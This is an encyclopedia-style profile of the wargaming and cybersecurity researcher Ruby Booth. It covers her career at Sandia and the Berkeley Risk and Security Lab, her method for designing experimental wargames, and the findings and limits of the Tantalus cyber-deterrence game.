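# Ruby Booth: career and research at Sandia National Laboratories and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab

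## Education, career and institutions

Ruby E. Booth is a cybersecurity and wargaming researcher on the staff of Sandia National Laboratories in Livermore, California. She is also a non-resident fellow of the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab (BRSL), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. She studies deterrence (discouraging an attack by making attackers expect to lose more than they would gain), the risks of artificial intelligence, and how people make decisions about computer security. Much of her deterrence work uses wargames, structured games in which people make decisions in a simulated conflict.

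Booth's most recent author note lists her as a principal member of technical staff at Sandia National Laboratories and as affiliated with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. The note accompanies *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, an article she and Reddie published on 30 July 2026 in the online magazine War on the Rocks.

### Sandia and the Berkeley lab

Sandia is a United States national laboratory with roots in nuclear weapons engineering. It is a federally funded research and development center, meaning that the government pays for long-term research and a contractor runs the institution. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *About Sandia*, the contractor is a subsidiary of Honeywell and works for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the nuclear stockpile. Sandia has about 16,300 staff, about 7,500 of them with advanced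 degrees, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Overview 2025* (2026). Its headquarters are in Albuquerque, New Mexico, and Booth works at its second laboratory, in Livermore.

The Berkeley Risk and Security Lab (BRSL), which is far younger than Sandia, describes its purpose as bringing academic research on technology and security into policy. It also serves as a shared resource for the Berkeley campus. It started with $1.86 million in seed money from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. Founders Pledge's undated announcement, *Berkeley Risk and Security Lab*, places the lab inside Berkeley's Center for Security in Politics, with ties to the Goldman School of Public Policy and the School of Information. The lab's initial agenda covered the dangers of new military technologies and what governments can do about autonomous systems in war.

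The political scientist Andrew Reddie founded BRSL and is its faculty director, according to Tech Policy Press' *Andrew W. Reddie*. Leah Walker is the lab director, according to Lawfare's *Leah Walker*.

Founders Pledge made the grant partly because it expected BRSL to criticise government programmes where they deserved it. It saw this as an advantage over institutions that depend on government money, such as federally funded research and development centers. Sandia is one of these centers, so the comparison covers both of Booth's affiliations. It is hardly neutral, since it comes from a funder explaining its own grant, but the two institutions do have different sources of funding. Reddie is also affiliated with both, as a non-resident fellow in Sandia's case.

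### Education and earlier work

Booth has a PhD in business administration with a concentration in management information systems, the study of how organisations use and run their computer systems, according to her undated Sandia National Laboratories staff biography, *Ruby E. Booth, Ph.D*. Before she went into national security, she worked in the hobby game industry for more than a decade, according to Connections UK's *Speaker and Chair biographies* for a professional wargaming conference in September 2025. Neither biography names a games company or makes clear whether the games work came before the doctorate or overlapped with it.

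The biographies also leave out the university and the year of the degree. Booth is probably the Ruby E. Booth who completed a PhD in business administration at the University of Memphis in 2019, with a dissertation on how people respond to data breaches (Booth, 2019, *Individual Online Routines*). The committee chair's CV lists Ruby Booth as defending that summer, though under a different dissertation title (University of Memphis, 2024, *Sandra Marie Richardson, PhD*). Memphis also offers a concentration in the same field (University of Memphis, *PhD Management Information Systems*). The match rests on name, degree and field, because neither Sandia nor Connections UK mentions Memphis and the Memphis records do not mention Sandia.

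If the dissertation is hers, it shows where her later interests started. Booth applied routine activity theory from criminology, which holds that a crime happens when a motivated offender meets a potential target and no capable guardian is around. The guardian of personal data is usually a company, and people have little or no control over how well it protects their data. Booth interviewed users about the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax and the Facebook–Cambridge Analytica affair, which became public in 2018. Some users could not identify who was guarding their data, and some came to see the companies holding it as adversaries. Users reported limited changes in their online routines after a breach. Interviews like these are useful for learning how people reason about a breach, but much less so for estimating how common each reaction is.

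The same name is on some earlier conference papers from Memphis, and the same caution about identity applies. In *Security Risks Related to Employee “Extra-Role” Creation of an “Online-persona”* (2016), Booth, Richardson and Simon set out to model how cybercriminals pick targets from the personas that employees create online, which their employers do not control. Shi, Booth and Simon published *The Iterative Effect of IT Identity on Employee Cybersecurity Compliance Behaviors* in 2017. The University of Memphis also has a 2016 workshop paper by Booth, Richardson and Simon on how people from under-represented groups enter cybersecurity careers.

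### What her biographies list as her interests

According to Sandia's staff biography, Booth specialises in "the interaction between human motivation and infosec [information security] decision making". At Livermore she is a national security systems analyst and the cybersecurity expert on broader security problems. The biography is undated and its newest publications are from 2021, but MxD, a US digital-manufacturing institute that recorded a talk with her on 24 June 2025, used the same text in its *Webinar* (2025).

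Booth's emphasis had shifted by September 2025, when her Connections UK biography listed her fields as cyber risk analysis, experimental wargaming and ethical AI development. She was then working on the digital assurance of high-consequence systems (establishing that the computers inside them can be trusted), on integrated deterrence and analytic gaming, and on the effects of emerging technology on global stability. The July 2026 author note lists only her positions, not her interests.

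Booth's own slides suggest continuity between her work in psychology and her work on strategy. In *Understanding the Cyber Conflict Landscape*, a talk given on 4 October 2021, Booth (2021) called the usual labels for attackers unhelpful. The labels range from "script kiddies", who use tools that other people wrote, through criminals and politically motivated hackers to well-resourced teams that work for states. She proposed describing attackers by their resources, motives, goals, commitment, knowledge of the target system and vulnerability to retaliation. She considered an attacker's tools a poor guide because anyone can build, borrow or buy them, and a crude tool can do as much damage as a sophisticated one. Deterrence also depends on an attacker's motive and vulnerability to retaliation, so studying why people attack leads fairly directly to studying how to deter them.

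### What makes a wargame experimental

In a set of lecture slides, Reddie (2024) sorts the uses of wargames into education, training and analysis. A game meant to teach officers succeeds if they remember the lesson, but a game for analysis has to support a conclusion about the real world. Reddie finds the traditional design inadequate for analysis.

Some problems come from how people run the games. A traditional game is hard to repeat, so nobody can tell whether a second group of players would have done the same thing. The players may not represent the people whose decisions are at issue. A "white cell", the team of umpires, often decides what happens after each move, and the outcome then depends partly on the umpires' beliefs. The sponsor may have a stake in the answer. Data collection is often an afterthought left to note-takers, the results aren't shared, and designers treat their games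 as intellectual property, so an outsider who doubts a finding may have nothing to check it against.

In an experimental wargame, many groups play under controlled conditions so that the results can test a hypothesis. A slide deck from Sandia National Laboratories lists four requirements: randomization, controllability, instrumentation and neutrality. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a new weapon makes escalation more likely could build two versions of a game that differ only in whether players have the weapon (controllability) and assign players to them at random (randomization). She also has to record what the players do (instrumentation), which is simple if they play online and the software logs each move. The rules must not push players towards one answer (neutrality). If the game gave points for attacking, players would attack often because of the scoring.

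With enough games, a difference between the two groups is then evidence that the weapon caused it, at least among those players and in that game. Randomization does not show whether ministers and generals would behave the same way. Booth and Reddie acknowledge the problem, but reply that real-world data on these questions are so scarce that "the alternative to wargaming data is no data at all", though they say this is true only "to some extent". This scarcity is a decent reason to collect game data, but it does not show how far the data can be relied on.

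### PEGASIS and her co-authors

Sandia's work of this kind is part of a programme called PEGASIS. *Experimental Wargaming and Emerging Military Capabilities in the NATO Context* (Lakkaraju and Reddie, 2020) gives its full name as the Program for Experimental Gaming and Analysis of Strategic Interaction Scenarios. Sandia leads it, and UC Berkeley is the main partner. Sandia's programme page lists two current projects. Tracing House, funded from Sandia's own research budget, is about communication, conflict and deterrence in cyberspace, and it produced the online game Tantalus. GRAND, funded by NATO's Allied Command Transformation, develops games in which players practise reaching consensus during a crisis. Booth has contributed to both lines of work. She co-wrote the 2026 article on Tantalus, and in 2021 she and Joshua Letchford wrote a draft ruleset for a game called Assent under the heading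 "Gaming Research for Alliance Network Dynamics", whose initials are GRAND.

The team's first experimental wargame, SIGNAL, came out of the Project on Nuclear Gaming, which ran from 2017 to 2019 with money from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. Berkeley led the project, with Sandia and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory as partners. It studied how nuclear weapons with "tailored effects" would change the escalation of a conflict. Booth and Reddie call SIGNAL "our prior game", but "our" refers to the team. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, the paper by Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues that describes the game, has 23 authors, and Booth is not one of them. The earliest works on her Sandia page date from 2021, two years after the project ended.

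Booth's recurring co-authors Letchford, Reddie, Bethany Goldblum, Kiran Lakkaraju and Jason Reinhardt had already co-written the SIGNAL paper, which lists Letchford, Lakkaraju and Reinhardt at Sandia. Lakkaraju is a computer scientist with the same staff rank as Booth who works with machine learning, simulation, online experiments and wargames, according to the personal web page *Principal Member of Technical Staff at Sandia National Labs*. Goldblum is an associate professor of nuclear engineering at Berkeley and sits on BRSL's faculty advisory board, according to Lawfare's *Bethany Goldblum*. Reddie is an associate research professor at the Goldman School. He studies nuclear weapons policy, cybersecurity and AI governance, as well as experiments and wargames as methods for social science, according to *Andrew Reddie*, a profile from IGCC, the University of California's institute on global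 conflict. Booth thus joined a group that already had a method and a working game, and she brought a background in security behaviour and commercial games.

### Main publications and talks

Booth's 2021 slides on cyber conflict are marked "unclassified unlimited release". Because Sandia is a nuclear weapons laboratory, she may well have written other work there that is not public, so the works below may be only part of her output at Sandia. The 2021 titles are from her Sandia staff page.

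- **2021, alone:** *Understanding the Cyber Conflict Landscape* (talk, 4 October); *Playing on the Edge*, on ethical pitfalls in wargaming; *More is not better when Designing Ethical AI/ML*, which Sandia lists twice with the last two abbreviations swapped.
- **2021, with Letchford:** *Wargaming when War is not the Answer*, on games about resolving conflicts collectively; the draft ruleset for Assent.
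- **June 2022, with Lakkaraju and Reddie:** *An overview of Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories*, a conference presentation in the publications database of Sandia National Laboratories.
- **February 2023, with Reddie, Goldblum, Lakkaraju and Reinhardt:** *Wargames as Data*, on the trade-offs that a wargame designer faces.
- **2023, with many co-authors:** a paper on confidence-building measures for AI, meaning steps that make rivals more predictable to each other.
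- **24 June 2025:** a recorded webinar for MxD.
- **11 September 2025, alone:** Booth's *Dangers and Benefits of Generative AI use in Wargaming* (2025), a talk at the Connections UK conference at Brunel University. The programme from Connections UK (2025) also has her giving the summary advice at the end of the AI session.
- **30 July 2026, with Reddie:** *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, on the results from Tantalus.

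## How to design a wargame that produces usable data

Researchers who study cyber conflict have few cases to observe. States have rarely used cyber weapons openly in war, and attacks with physical effects are rarer still. Governments keep their most sophisticated operations secret, so the public record probably overrepresents attacks by non-state groups with readily available tools. Analysts disagree about how likely cyberattacks are to escalate a conflict, and the known cases are too few and too patchy to settle the question. Wargames are one way to generate more data. The chapter *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) starts from this shortage and describes the compromises a designer has to make to get data worth analysing.

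The chapter's title was changed before publication to "Cyber Wargames as Synthetic Data". It is chapter 2 of *Cyber Wargaming*, a collection edited by Smith, Kollars and Schechter. Georgetown University Press dates the book to January 2024, but one library catalogue lists it under 2023, its copyright date.

### The trilemma

Reddie and colleagues argue that a designer of research games wants three things that are in tension: analytical utility (how well the game can be used to test hypotheses), contextual realism (how faithfully it represents the real situation), and engagement (how absorbed the players become). They call this the wargame designer's trilemma and examine the goals in pairs.

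Wargame designers have to balance analytical utility against contextual realism. A game with all the detail of a real crisis has so many possible causes that nobody can tell which one influenced the players' decisions. If the designer removes too much detail, the players may lack whatever would have driven their decisions in real life. For example, leaving the map out of a game about managing resources in cyberspace may make the players' actions easy to measure but hard for the players to interpret.

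Players can also add realism that a game's designers didn't intend. In SIGNAL, the team's earlier game about nuclear escalation, the countries had no real names, but players treated a large country at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe. This is a serious problem for an experiment because someone who believes she is playing Russia may do what she thinks Russia would do. The researcher then learns how she sees Russia, rather than how a nuclear-armed state reacts to a new weapon. Letchford and colleagues found the effect when they tested early designs, so they redrew the map to look as little as possible like the real world. They also avoided a red country because players might take it for an enemy.

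Abstraction probably does not remove the problem entirely. *Thinking Generically and Specifically in International Relations Survey Experiments* reports surveys in Brazil, China, Sweden, Japan and Ukraine in which about 20% of respondents thought of specific countries even though the researchers had encouraged them not to.

SIGNAL's designers also gave up realism to keep the rules neutral. They built in no norm against nuclear weapons and made nuclear attacks cost about as much as other military actions. Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, analysed 425 online games, and their regression implies that players used nuclear weapons in about 73% of the games with only traditional warheads. No state has used one in war since 1945. The missing norm and the low stakes of a browser game may each explain some of that gap. The useful result is the difference in nuclear use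 between two versions of the game, not the 73% itself, which doesn't forecast what leaders would do.

**Contextual realism and engagement.** Reddie and colleagues imagine a game in which a national leader must also choose the rations, uniforms and camp layout for thousands of troops. These details are realistic, but most people would find the game unplayable. In a game about a single squad, a few of them could help a player care about "her" soldiers. The right level of detail therefore depends on whose decisions the researcher is studying.

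Engagement matters for the data because bored players may choose at random. The consequences of a decision in a game matter to players only as far as they care about the outcome, whereas in life people have to live with them. An attractive map, a coherent theme and small touches of story help keep players engaged.

**Engagement and analytical utility.** Games with the fewest decisions are often the best for analysis, but few people want to play them. Each extra option spreads the same number of games over more possible outcomes, so researchers need more games to detect an effect. Even SIGNAL's 425 games left the effect of tailored weapons, such as low-yield warheads, very uncertain. Adding these weapons raised the estimated odds of nuclear use by 2%, but given the standard error Reddie and Goldblum report, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of more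 than half.

Features that keep players interested can also distort the results. SIGNAL had a winner and a fixed length of five rounds, so players could attack in the last round without fear of retaliation. When Reddie and Goldblum dropped the last round, the estimated increase in the odds rose from 2% to 24%, but was still not statistically significant.

Online play gives the fullest record, but players disengage more easily than they do around a table. *Experiences with SIGNAL* (Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju, 2021) describes how the team borrowed from commercial video games to hold players' attention, with time limits on moves and a look reminiscent of the strategy game *Civilization*. The right level of complexity depends on the players. Reddie and colleagues expect hobbyists to enjoy rules that would put off a policymaker.

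### Three cyber games compared

The chapter applies the trilemma to three existing games about escalation. In the International Crisis War Game, experts in nuclear and cyber policy play a national security cabinet for three hours. The researchers vary parts of the scenario to see how cyberattacks on nuclear command and communication systems affect decisions about nuclear weapons. The countries are fictional and the adversary follows a script, so every team faces the same opponent, but nothing a team does in the first round changes the second. Reddie and colleagues judge that this game maximises analytical utility. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), a later paper by the game's researchers, reports on a cyber-nuclear wargame with 580 players, a large number for games of this kind.

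Island Intercept is a contest between the United States and China that begins with a crisis over Taiwan. Players choose cyber capabilities from cards that list costs, benefits and chances of success, and an umpire rolls dice to determine the results. Each side's actions affect the other, and Reddie and colleagues place the game closest to engagement. They worry that players will act out a caricature of Washington or Beijing. The game's designers also use it to prepare a survey experiment, which Reddie and colleagues consider a good remedy.

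Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano's escalation game gives each player one of four briefing packets, which vary whether the crisis includes a cyberattack and whether the player can respond with one. This lets the researchers separate the effect of suffering a cyberattack from the effect of being able to launch one. More than 250 students, officials, officers and private-sector employees have played the game. The packets imitate US National Security Council documents, which adds realism, but players face no live opponent. The chapter places the game closer to analytical utility than it places Island Intercept.

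These placements are the authors' judgements, and they did not measure how engaged anyone was. A cabinet of real experts arguing for three hours may well be absorbed even if the plot is fixed. Realism is also hard to reduce to one position on a diagram. Island Intercept uses real countries, yet Paul Kearney reports in his review of the book, Air University Press' *Cyber Wargaming*, that the game's designers concede their treatment of cyber operations may not be perfectly realistic.

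### Wargames and other ways of getting data

Reddie and colleagues use the same three goals to compare wargames with other methods. Real cases are completely realistic and their "players" are fully engaged, but they are noisy, and nobody can rerun them with one thing changed. Computer models are good at isolating a cause, but they often assume that people are rational or perfectly informed, and the results may be, in the chapter's phrase, "perfect, but perfectly inhuman". Models built on the opinions of a few experts inherit those experts' biases.

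In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups of people different versions of a scenario and compare their answers. The samples can be very large. But respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly, they tend to describe their ideals more than their behaviour, and they have no opponent who responds. A wargame can supply the opponent and the consequences. The paper therefore places wargames in the middle, as "something of a Goldilocks method", and suggests combining methods so that each compensates for another's weakness.

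The authors design wargames, so a direct test of the method is useful. Reddie and Goldblum ran one by also putting SIGNAL's question to survey respondents, who advised a leader through a dispute over a military base, a cyberattack of unknown origin and a nuclear threat. Tailored weapons made nuclear use more likely in the survey, and the effect was statistically significant there but not in the game.

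The evidence doesn't establish that people become more careful once an opponent can hit back. The game's estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be fairly large, so one significant result and one insignificant result don't show that the methods disagree. If they do disagree, there is no way to check which is closer to the truth, because the game was built to make up for a lack of real cases.

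Researchers using either method must also decide who should take part. Some scholars hold that studying how senior policymakers decide requires senior policymakers as participants, while others find little difference between elites and the public. The chapter leaves this open. Reddie and Goldblum found negligible differences in overall nuclear use between games with more players who had markers of expertise and games with fewer. But a high-yield weapon was significantly more likely to be used in games with more players from national security jobs, so I don't consider the question settled.

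### Booth's procedure for deciding what to include

The chapter says designers must strike a balance but gives them little help in finding it. Booth offered a procedure in her own talk on 27 February 2023, in the game-design track of a workshop in Honolulu, according to the Military Operations Research Society's *Agenda for Wargaming Pacific Partners* (2023).

*Optimizing Contextual Realism* (Booth, 2023) treats realism as a set of choices about which parts of reality to include, in how much detail, and which to simplify or omit. Booth gives four reasons why realism matters. Players' decisions must resemble real ones, sponsors expect a world they recognise, and findings carry over only to situations that share the game's realities. A game also becomes harder whenever it departs from what players expect, because they have to keep the difference in mind.

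Her procedure has eight steps:

1. Accept that the game cannot include everything.
2. Identify the central question.
3. Review theory, earlier research, expert opinion and common sense.
4. List everything the game could include.
5. Divide the list into essentials and "nice to haves".
6. Cut all the nice-to-haves.
7. Repeat until what remains is simple and salient.
8. Review the design and test it with players.

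She calls a game "simple" if, among other things, every action has a real-world counterpart and players don't have to rely on memory. She calls it "salient" if it includes the factors that are important according to theory and experts, and gives players the information they need to act sensibly. Her example of cutting detail is Assent, the game about reaching consensus in an alliance. It kept the real obstacles to effective action but skipped over a multi-step process and left out a parallel committee. Tantalus, the later cyber game, was designed around what sets cyber operations apart from other weapons.

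To illustrate these steps, suppose a designer wants to know whether companies warn each other about a cyberattack sooner if the warning stays confidential. In the game, two players each run a port that hackers may have broken into. Port managers tell the designer that a warning protects the neighbouring port, but that customers may leave a port that admits to a breach.

Her first list includes customers, the spread of the attack, the option to warn, the confidentiality rule, insurance, a regulator, types of malware, staff shifts, the weather and the names of real ports. She first cuts malware types, shifts and weather because they affect neither motive. She also cuts the real names, since players might bring in what they know about Rotterdam. She keeps insurance and the regulator at first because managers mention them so often, but cuts them in the second round after deciding that she can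 answer her question without them. This leaves the first four items on her list. She assigns pairs of players at random to confidential or public warnings, and the software records when each player warns the other.

Then she tests it, and almost everyone sends a warning immediately in both versions, so she has no difference to measure. The players have no reason to wait because they are certain that hackers have broken in. Real companies often start with an ambiguous alert, so she adds false alarms, which were not on her list. She also notices that players stop warning each other in the final round, when their neighbour's goodwill can no longer help them. She fixes this problem, which SIGNAL also had, by hiding the number of rounds.

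Step 5 is the hard part. Booth's procedure requires the designer to justify each element, but it doesn't establish which ones are essential, and two competent designers could end up with different games. Testing catches some mistakes, but it is much better at exposing a game that produces no variation than one that produces plausible behaviour for the wrong reasons.

### Do the goals really exclude each other?

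Reddie and colleagues use the word trilemma "in a broad sense", for goals that are "at least somewhat incompatible", and they call their model a simplification. The wargame trilemma is less strict than the kind found in economics, where the word usually means that you can have two of three things but never all three. For example, a country cannot combine a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and an independent interest-rate policy.

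Their examples show that the goals can support each other as well as compete. A well-drawn map makes a game more realistic and more engaging, and engaged players think about their choices, which makes the data better for analysis. Booth's point about memory is similar, because a realistic rule can be easier to learn than an artificial one. Voorhees observes in *BOOK REVIEW*, a review of the collection, that players can get bored when a game is too complex or too simple. So a designer with a crude game can probably improve on all three goals at once before facing hard trade-offs between them.

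The chapter's triangular diagram can show a designer's priorities, but not that one game is better than another on every criterion. Moving a game towards one corner moves it away from at least one of the others, whatever the game's quality.

How much realism a wargame needs is an empirical question, and opinions differ. In Lux Capital's podcast *why immersion and not realism is critical for wargaming*, David Banks, who co-wrote the book's chapter on Island Intercept, discussed why engagement is a more useful measure than realism. Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2023), in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, question the usual assumption in political science that more context means less experimental control, and note how little systematic evidence researchers have to guide them. A direct test would be to run one wargame at several levels of detail and measure both player engagement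 and whether the main result changes, though this would take a lot of games. A result that held at every level of detail could still be wrong about real crises, and Booth's Sandia colleagues Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta (2023) list how to validate wargames among their open questions in *Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories*.

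## What the Tantalus game found about deterring cyberattacks

A state can deter an attack by threatening punishment, which raises the attacker's expected losses, or by building better defences, which lower the expected gain. Uribe, Bonin and colleagues (2020) count both as deterrence in *Why does cyber deterrence fail, and when might it succeed?*, a Sandia report that Booth co-wrote. Tantalus, the online game that Booth helped design, is about threats of punishment.

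It is hard to know when a deterrent threat has worked. Booth and Reddie imagine that the nation of Purple warns the republic of Green that it will answer an attack on its infrastructure with a nuclear strike, and Green does nothing. An outside observer can't tell whether the threat stopped an attack or Green never planned one. Failures are much easier to spot because the attack happens, so a list of known cases will tend to include the failures and miss the successes.

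Cyber operations add further problems because victims often detect an intrusion late and may not be able to identify the intruder quickly or confidently enough to retaliate. They may also be unable to tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack.

A state can make a threat more believable by demonstrating a weapon, as with a missile test. But demonstrating a cyber weapon helps the target find and fix the weakness that the weapon exploits, and the target might also copy the weapon. The Sandia team called this the communication-capability trade-off and originally planned Tantalus to study it.

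### Booth's earlier work on cyber deterrence

Booth co-wrote the 2020 report with ten others. Uribe and colleagues argue that deterrence is worth studying even if it often fails, because a defender has to guard every entry point while an attacker needs only one, which makes perfect defence effectively impossible. They also criticise sorting cyber incidents by whether they amount to a "use of force", which would justify a forceful response under international law. States seem to design many of their cyber operations to stay below that threshold, so it is a poor guide to what attackers want or what might stop them.

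The report offers a framework for judging which threats might influence an attacker. It illustrates the framework with one scenario, treating separately how to deter an attacker from planting malware and from using it to cause a power cut. One scenario cannot show when deterrence works in general, and the report calls for more scenarios.

In her October 2021 talk on cyber conflict, Booth listed as myths both the claim that cyber deterrence is impossible and the claim that it is working. She thought deterrence probably works differently above and below the threshold of armed conflict. She also insisted that any discussion be clear about "what you are trying to deter".

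The 2026 article applies that advice to the term "cyber deterrence", which has two common meanings:

- **Deterring with cyber threats:** a state threatens a cyberattack in order to prevent an attack of any kind.
- **Deterring cyber operations:** a state threatens punishment of any kind in order to prevent a cyber operation.

Deterring with cyber threats and deterring cyber operations overlap when a state threatens a cyberattack to prevent one. But someone can believe, without contradiction, that cyber threats are weak deterrents and that cyber operations are easy to deter, for example with threats of conventional force.

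### The design of Tantalus

Letchford, Booth and colleagues (2021) presented an early design to outside advisers in *Tracing House Advisory Committee Meeting*. The slides list Booth under game design, on a team of more than a dozen people. The early version had no nuclear weapons, but the finished game includes them.

Each of the three players leads a fictional country with scores for mining, manufacturing and infrastructure. To win, a player needs three victory points, which she can earn by, for example, having the highest score in a sector, keeping all her scores above 12, or stealing three state secrets. Several players can win, or nobody. According to Sandia Lab News' *Researchers develop tantalizing method to study cyberdeterrence*, the game lasts between 12 and 18 rounds. Players don't know the number in advance, which reduces the problem of last-round attacks seen in SIGNAL.

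The game has a third player because deterrence makes little sense in a strict two-player contest. If every loss for Green is a gain for Orange, Orange wants to hurt Green whatever Green does and gains nothing by holding back. With a third player, a fight between Orange and Green can leave both worse off.

*Tantalus* gives players three ways to attack, according to the rules on its website. Kinetic (conventional physical) attacks do the most predictable damage. Cyberattacks are less predictable and keep the attacker anonymous for two rounds. Nuclear attacks damage all three of the target's scores and permanently lower the maximum for one of them, but they also harm the third player and damage the attacker more than the other types of attack do.

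### One turn, step by step

Suppose Orange has a manufacturing score of 16 and Green has 15. Only the leader in manufacturing earns the victory point, so Green has a reason to attack.

1. **Plan.** Green commits to a cyberattack on Orange's manufacturing. Orange doesn't see his plan.
2. **Threaten.** Orange notices that Green is one point behind and guesses what he might do. She spends resources on a threat to strike his infrastructure with conventional weapons if he attacks her manufacturing.
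3. **Revise.** Green's plan violates the threat, so the game lets him change it. He drops the attack and invests in his own manufacturing instead.
4. **Execute.** The game carries out the investment.

Orange sees only that Green invested. The researchers also have Green's original plan, and they count his change of mind as a success for deterrence. The table compares this with other possible outcomes of the round.

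| Green's plan | Green's final action | Effect of Orange's threat |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Orange | Invest | It worked |
| Attack Orange | Attack Orange | It failed, and Orange may now retaliate at a reduced cost |
| Invest | Invest | None, since Green had no attack to call off |
| Attack Orange | Attack Purple | It protected Orange, but Purple suffers |

Only someone who knew Green's plan could tell the first row from the third. The last row is harder to classify because Booth and Reddie describe success both as standing down and as revising a planned action, and they don't explain how they count an attack that moves to another victim.

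The method probably misses some successes. Threats stay active in later rounds, so a player who remembers an old threat may never plan the attack, leaving no revision to record.

Some of the revisions counted as deterrence may also be ordinary second thoughts. Players get a chance to revise only if their plan violates a threat, so the researchers can't measure how often unthreatened players would have changed their minds. This makes it harder to estimate how often threats work, but it matters less for comparing one kind of threat with another, since second thoughts should be about equally common in both groups.

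### Results from 394 games

Sandia released the game to the public, and 1,090 people played 394 three-player games, so some must have played more than once. The researchers gave different groups of players different kinds of threats to choose from.

The team published preliminary findings in September 2022, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Researchers develop a tantalizing method to study cyberdeterrence*, which gives no figures from them. In a July 2026 article, Booth and Reddie give the direction of three main results and call the evidence statistically significant, but they don't include effect sizes or margins of error, or describe the players' backgrounds or the experimental groups.

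Cyber threats changed players' plans less often than nuclear threats did. Booth and Reddie infer that players did not doubt an opponent's ability to carry out a cyber threat, but perceived cyber threats differently from nuclear ones. A simpler explanation may be that nuclear attacks do more damage under the game's rules, so a player who only counted points would fear them more. The article doesn't compare cyber threats with conventional ones, which would be more informative because the designers wanted those two kinds of attack to have a similar impact.

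**Players were just as likely to call off a planned cyber operation as a planned conventional attack.** Booth and Reddie consider this good news because many scholars and policymakers doubt that anyone can deter cyber operations. The designers tried to make the two kinds of attack similar, which may explain part of the result. But they kept some differences that should make cyberattacks harder to deter, above all the attacker's two rounds of anonymity. If players had expected this anonymity to help them escape punishment, they should have ignored threats more often when planning a cyberattack than when planning a conventional one.

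The strength of this evidence depends on when the game lets players retaliate. If an opponent ignores a player's threat, the game offers that player the option to retaliate, but its website does not make clear whether the offer comes immediately after a cyberattack. If it does, the offer reveals the attacker, and Tantalus removes much of the attribution problem in the cases that matter for deterrence, where a player has made a threat.

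The comparison also has statistical weaknesses. Players chose their own attacks, so those who planned cyberattacks may have differed from those who planned conventional ones. "Just as likely" also needs a margin of error, because SIGNAL's main result, which likewise showed no significant difference, was still compatible with a large one.

Players made far fewer threats to prevent cyber operations than to prevent conventional attacks. Booth and Reddie call this a paradox, because threats worked about equally well against both. They suggest that players accepted cyber operations as inevitable.

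That is plausible, but players could have had other reasons. Threats use up resources, and a player can make only two per round, so it makes sense to save them for the attacks that seem most likely or most harmful. Players may also have doubted that they could identify a cyberattacker in time to punish them. The researchers could test these explanations by asking players what they expected their opponents to do.

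The equal success rate also doesn't show that more threats would have worked. Players may have threatened cyberattackers mainly when they expected the threat to succeed, in which case the threats they decided against would have succeeded less often. The researchers could check this by having the game issue some threats at random.

### The policy conclusion

Booth and Reddie conclude that governments may be neglecting deterrence as an effective tool against cyberattacks. Policymakers often discuss resilience, defence and recovery, but they want deterrence to have "a more prominent place in cyber strategy". Booth and Reddie argue that a government that treats cyber operations as inevitable may miss chances to prevent them.

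To show that the players' resignation matches official thinking, the article quotes the US Department of Defense's 2023 cyber strategy, which says that cyber capabilities have little deterrent effect on their own. This seems to mix up the two meanings that the article separates. The quoted line is about cyber weapons as a means of punishment, and it fits the finding that cyber threats are relatively weak. It doesn't imply that the department has given up on deterring cyber operations by other means.

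The United States called for deterring cyberattacks in its cyber strategies of 2009, 2011 and 2015 and in its 2017 National Security Strategy, according to Uribe and colleagues. A general policy is different from a threat against a specific opponent, so governments may still make too few threats. Tantalus can't establish whether they do, because it provides evidence about players rather than governments.

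### Do players behave like governments?

The most obvious objection to all three results is that people playing an online game may not behave like governments, so the results may lack external validity, meaning they may not hold outside the experiment. A president who misjudges a threat may lose lives, allies and an election rather than a game, and decides with the help of advisers and intelligence agencies.

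Booth and Reddie accept that this is a concern. They reply that real-world data is scarce, that the game's scenarios reflect the context and complexity of real policy, and that wargames are often better than computer models because they involve human decisions.

The claim about realistic scenarios is not very convincing for Tantalus, because each country in the game consists mainly of three scores. The 2021 design also ruled out chat between players so that every threat would have a fixed form that the software could record. This makes the experiment easier to analyse, but real governments often send vague or deniable messages that their rivals can misread, and a game without chat can't capture many of those misunderstandings.

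The game also makes punishment easier than it is in reality. In the 2021 slides, Letchford and colleagues cite three questions that Martin Libicki of the RAND Corporation raised about cyber deterrence in 2009: whether the victim knows who attacked, whether it can put the attacker's assets at risk, and whether it can do so repeatedly. The game gave all players all capabilities at all times, so the answer to the last two questions is largely yes, which favours deterrence.

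Players whose threats fail also get a discount on retaliation. Kelvin, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) explain in a project poster, *Contextualizing and Characterizing Cyber Deterrence*, that threats backed by this benefit simulate real pressures such as damage to reputation and economic sanctions. But nobody knows how large the discount should be, and a larger one makes threats more believable. So the share of threats that succeed in Tantalus is weak evidence of the share that would succeed between states. Comparisons between kinds of threat are more likely to apply to states, if the rules treat each kind realistically.

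The comparison with computer models is more convincing. A model of perfectly rational players might not have produced so few threats against cyber operations, because its builders would have had to assume how people choose their threats. The game at least gives researchers a pattern to look for in real governments.

### The case against cyber deterrence

Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argued in 2017 that deterrence is not a credible strategy for cyberspace. Traditional deterrence succeeds when a threat keeps an opponent from acting. In cyberspace, states constantly operate against each other, mostly in ways too minor to justify a war. On this view, a state that waits and threatens will keep losing ground, so it should instead keep disrupting its opponents' operations, an approach called persistent engagement. The Department of Defense adopted it in 2018, as Hurel and Mott (2025)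 recount in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*.

The argument was still going on in autumn 2026. Jason Healey and Jack Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, doubted that constant offensive operations would bring long-term stability. Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Harknett (2026) defended the theory behind the approach in *A Rejoinder to Healey and Snyder*. Hurel and Mott think that rejecting deterrence altogether would paralyse policy, and point out that victims can now identify attackers faster and more precisely.

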